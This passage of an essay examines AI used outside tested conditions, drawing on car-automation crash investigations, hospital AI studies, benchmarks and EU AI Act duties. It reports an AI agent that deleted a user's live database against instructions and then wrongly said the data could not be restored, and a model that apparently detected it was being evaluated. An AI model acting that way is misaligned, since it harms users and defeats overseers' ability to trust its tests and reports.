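The categories are much harder to monitor than a wind speed. "Human health" has no numerical range, and it covers questions about both sunscreen and the dose of a heart drug. A monitor would have to classify each request, and a single conversation can move between several categories. Khlaaf intended the scheme mainly for risk assessment and left open how to estimate the likelihood of each harm.

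A company can make the problem easier to manage by choosing a narrow use, such as answering questions about its own products. It can then collect real questions, test the model on a realistic mix of them, and pass other kinds of questions to a person.

Covering all of Khlaaf's domain would take far more work. She lists 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics as a starting point, which makes 323 combinations. Running 3,000 tests for each would take 969,000 tests, and even if none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for each combination would still be 0.1%. A computer can run that many tests quickly, but in fields such as law and medicine, someone also has to determine which answers are right.

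## What happens when people use AI outside its tested conditions

People use models before anyone has tested them on that scale. The best evidence of what happens then comes from cars, where makers state the conditions their driving systems are designed for and investigators reconstruct the crashes. There are also some careful measurements from hospitals. For general-purpose models, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and individual incidents.

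### Autopilot on roads with cross-traffic

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. It is a Level 2 system, or partial automation, so the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. In its 2020 report on a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB listed the conditions that Tesla had given to owners:

- highways with a centre divider, no cross-traffic and clear lane markings
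- no city streets or constantly changing traffic
- no winding roads with sharp curves
- no bad weather with poor visibility

Drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever it detected lane markings. According to the NTSB, Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on, so Tesla could have added a check that blocked Autopilot on roads with cross-traffic.

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot near Williston, Florida, drove into the side of a truck's trailer crossing the highway and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. The same thing happened in Delray Beach in March 2019, on a road with more than 34 side roads and driveways within a five-mile area. The second car was travelling at 68 mph (109 km/h) and neither slowed down nor warned its driver. The NTSB attributed each crash to the truck driver failing to give way and the car driver relying too much on the automation.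 For Delray Beach, it also listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

After Williston, the NTSB had recommended that makers of Level 2 systems build in this limit. Five other manufacturers replied with the steps they were taking. Tesla did not formally respond, but told investigators that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla still had not answered, according to TTNews' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

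Tesla's argument has some merit. Ordinary cruise control also works on any road, and an attentive driver might have braked for either trailer. But the argument depends on drivers staying attentive, and NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* cites decades of research in several industries showing that people monitor automation poorly.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, and the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA replied that it had no plans to verify whether makers had such safeguards and would act if it found a trend of defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it relies on waiting for problems to occur.

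### Mountain View: a suitable road with faded lines

The Mountain View crash in March 2018 happened on a major highway, so a check on the type of road would not have prevented it. Autopilot steered a Tesla into the wedge of paved ground between the highway and an exit. It no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph, and the Tesla hit a barrier at 71 mph. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, died.

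Tesla's conditions included clear lane markings, and the lines there were worn. But the investigators could still see them easily, so a driver looking at the road could not have known that they were too faint for the software.

The automatic emergency brakes did not help either. The NTSB found that they were not designed or tested to work consistently above 50 mph, and NHTSA's own tests went no higher than 45 mph and used only targets shaped like vehicles. Braking distance grows with the square of speed:

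d = v² / 2a

Braking hard at 8 m/s², a car needs about 25 m to stop from 45 mph and about 61 m from 70 mph. A system that passes its tests at 45 mph therefore has to recognise an obstacle more than twice as far away to do equally well at 70 mph.

### What NHTSA found, and the recall

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these, the agency could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

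| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph a car travels about 156 m in five seconds, which is normally enough to react and stop. So a driver who was watching could probably have avoided more than half of these crashes.

The drivers had nevertheless met Autopilot's criteria for driver engagement, which relied on the force of their hands on the steering wheel. This force doesn't show whether drivers are paying attention, because they can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. At the time of the Mountain View crash, Autopilot also let drivers take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes on some highways. UN rules used in Europe required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its European cars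 were designed to comply.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in the US for a software update. In its recall report, Tesla stated that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was intended for controlled-access highways unless the driver was using a separate city-streets feature. Tesla also acknowledged that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

Four months later, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites further crashes after the update, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. About 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention.

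### Ford's BlueCruise and stationary cars at night

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness. Any driver may come across a stopped car on a highway at night, so a domain described as "highways" included a fairly ordinary situation that was probably beyond the systems.

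Ford also let drivers go hands-free in work zones, set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit and switch off the emergency braking. The Philadelphia car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A camera monitored where drivers were looking, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer, and it could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held in the same line of sight.

Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, since a system can work as designed and still fail in a situation it wasn't designed for. The drivers also bear much of the responsibility. One was drunk and probably using her phone, and the other was distracted by the navigation screen.

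According to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, NTSB vice chair Michael Graham complained that makers tell drivers about the systems' difficulty with stationary objects only in the owner's manual, which many people never read in full. The NTSB wants Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on. It also wants federal guidelines that set a maximum speed for each system according to its capabilities. With these changes, the car would enforce limits that drivers now have to read about in the manual.

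### A monitor that missed the glare

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has a runtime monitor that is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

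Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, so the visibility monitor probably has to judge visibility from the same images that glare has spoiled. Radar would have given it some independent information. Tesla developed an update, but its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that an engineering analysis typically precedes a recall.

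Similar crashes are still being reported. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal Tesla crashes from partly redacted federal records. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

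Nobody outside the companies can calculate reliable crash rates from these records, and the companies may not be able to either. Tesla's cars mostly send data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, but airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The NTSB asked for a rule requiring all new cars with partial automation to record whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and what faults it had.

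### Medical devices in new hospitals

A hospital can check a prediction against what later happened to each patient, so researchers can measure error rates that they can't measure for cars. In the best-known example, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program comes from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software. The study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

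| | Patients' hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 |
| Alerts that were right | about 843 |
| Cases of sepsis without an alert | about 1,709 |

In a Michigan study of patients from 2018 and 2019, Epic's sepsis program missed two thirds of the cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Epic had reported that the program would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In the study it did so 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected a much more useful tool than it got. Epic later revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

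Equipment and rooms can also differ from those used in the tests. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied clinics in Thailand where nurses used the company's AI to look for diabetic eye disease. The AI rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess, often because the room was not dark enough. Rejecting them was safer than guessing, but the fallback was to refer patients to a specialist, and some would have had to travel a long way for an examination they might not have needed.

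More recent evidence suggests that doctors often cannot find out whether a device suits their patients. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, reviewed 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 56% of the public summaries reported a clinical performance study. Fewer than a third of those studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age group. Manufacturers may have done unpublished tests, but a doctor choosing a device for a ward of 85-year-olds cannot use those results.

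Regulators have begun to deal with devices that change after approval. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Component Testing* that EU law requires manufacturers to keep monitoring medical devices on the market. The FDA has issued final guidance on plans that describe in advance how a manufacturer may change an AI device.

### Why general-purpose models have no table of limits

A naval architect can calculate a table of limits because a ship's stability depends mostly on a few quantities, such as draught and the height of the centre of gravity. Users of a general-purpose model can type anything, and nobody knows which features of a question determine whether the answer will be right. The model may answer one question correctly and another wrongly even though both look equally easy to the user.

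Engineers can't solve this with the methods they use for hardware. A manufacturer can run a thousand valves until they wear out and estimate how long the next one will last. Khlaaf points out that this works for random failures, but software failures are systematic, meaning every copy has the same flaw and fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Inspecting the design helps less than it does with ordinary software, because an AI model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

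Agents, models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, are harder still to test. Mirto and colleagues explain that an agent can take different actions from the same starting point, and its behaviour can change with its memory, tools and updates. They reviewed 262 papers on checking agents. The largest group, 105 papers, was mainly about behaviour, and only 14 were mainly about whether the results stay valid over time. The difference is large, although a single reviewer screened the papers and the counts do not measure their quality.

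A company can partly make up for the missing table by testing the model on its own work. If it tests 60 past cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate for similar cases is about 5%. When the provider changes the model, the company has to run the 60 cases again, which is easy if it has saved them with the right answers.

### How test results can mislead users

A model that scores well on a benchmark can still fail when it is asked the same question again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

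If the models had always failed on the same few questions, the stricter score would have stayed close to 97%. Five independent tries with a 97% chance each would all succeed 0.97⁵ = 86% of the time. This matches the stricter score, but the comparison is only a rough guide because repeated tries and variants are not independent. Still, a user who gets one correct answer has less reason than it seems to expect the same on a slightly different question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result may apply more to work with images than to work with text. The questions were also selected for difficulty, so 86% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate for ordinary work.

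A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this: their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. If a model acts more carefully when it detects a test, the results overstate how carefully it acts in ordinary use. The finding alone does not establish how much the behaviour changes.

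### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. By his public account, he had told the agent not to change anything without permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored them.

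Outsiders do not know what Replit had tested, so they cannot say that this use was untested. But the agent was working on live data protected only by a written instruction, much like a manual that tells drivers not to use Autopilot on roads with cross-traffic. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. After that change, an agent working on the development copy could make the same mistake without destroying the customer's data.

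The incident shows how a mistake by the software can become serious because of the access people give it. A single case doesn't show how often agents fail like this, and agents have improved a great deal since.

### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and medical devices.

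Providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse and, as far as technically feasible, remove risks through design before relying on warnings. Their instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy or create risks.

Deployers have to follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and make sure any input data they control suit its purpose. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must tell the provider and suspend its use. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could itself become responsible for the testing and instructions.

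Providers of general-purpose models have to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This is much less than a table of limits, and providers don't have to give it to the person typing a question.

| Duties | Date in the Act as adopted in 2024 | Latest date in the Commission's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
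| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, so companies should check the dates in the current version of the Act. These rules mostly don't apply to cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle type approval.

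This division of duties makes sense because the provider can test a system and the deployer knows how people are using it. But a provider can only state the limits it has found. The captain of the Bayesian also had an approved booklet, and following it did not protect the yacht in a condition nobody had assessed.

### Why a ban on untested use would go too far

Treating "not assessed" as "no" would have been a good rule for the Challenger launch. For a general-purpose model, it would forbid most of what people do with it, since nobody has tested most individual requests, yet the model handles many of them well. Even the runway detector described earlier, a much narrower program, did almost as well outside its stated approach path as inside it.

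The argument for caution is that users cannot tell how close they are to a failure. A crane operator who stops at 90% of the limit is safer than one who stops at 99%, because the stress in the cable rises steadily with the load. Questions to a model have no comparable scale, so users cannot stay 10% away from the point where the model starts to fail. Safety margins such as an α factor or a guard band require a known limit and an estimate of the measurement error, and users of a model have neither.

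AI may also fail without warning. A yacht heels further as the wind rises, but a model can give a wrong answer in the same confident style as a right one. The difference is one of degree, since the Titan's sensors never triggered a warning after its hull was damaged, and a thunderstorm can exceed any reasonable margin on a forecast. AI least resembles mechanical systems that fail gradually and whose physics is well understood.

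### Remedies that carry over

Limits enforced by design work well for AI when software can check them. A car can keep its automated driving system from turning on when it is on the wrong type of road, and a company can prevent an agent from reaching live data or paying out more than a set amount. These limits restrict what the model can damage, but they do not make it more accurate. They help little when the danger is in the content of an answer, such as a wrong dose that looks like any other number.

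Independent checks can work better for AI than they do at sea. A programmer can run tests on the code a model writes, and an accountant can recalculate a total. A second model is a weaker check if it learned from similar data, because it may make the same mistakes, just as two loading programs will agree if both are given the same wrong cargo weight.

People can also start with easy or low-stakes work, as a crew can first try an operation in mild weather. But they need to repeat the trial when the model changes, and success with short contracts is weak evidence that the model will handle long ones.

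Mistakes are often easier to undo in software than at sea, where a captain cannot reverse a capsizing. Lemkin could restore his database. It is therefore reasonable to let an agent try untested work on a copy, with a backup and a person who decides whether to keep the result. These safeguards do not help once the agent has sent an email or made a payment that nobody can recall.

People rely on human supervision more than any other remedy, but the evidence from cars is a reason for caution. A reviewer of a model that is right 97% of the time will see about 32 correct answers for every wrong one, and may soon stop reading closely. Supervision is more likely to work if the reviewer has a specific thing to check, enough time to check it and the authority to reject the result.

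The decision to use a model for something untested should depend mostly on whether someone can check the result and whether they can undo it. If both are easy, as with a first draft or a small program, there is little reason to wait for a formal assessment. If neither is possible, as with a drug that a nurse is about to inject, the strict rule from engineering still makes sense. For the many uses in between, the user can often take steps beforehand to make the result easier to check or undo.
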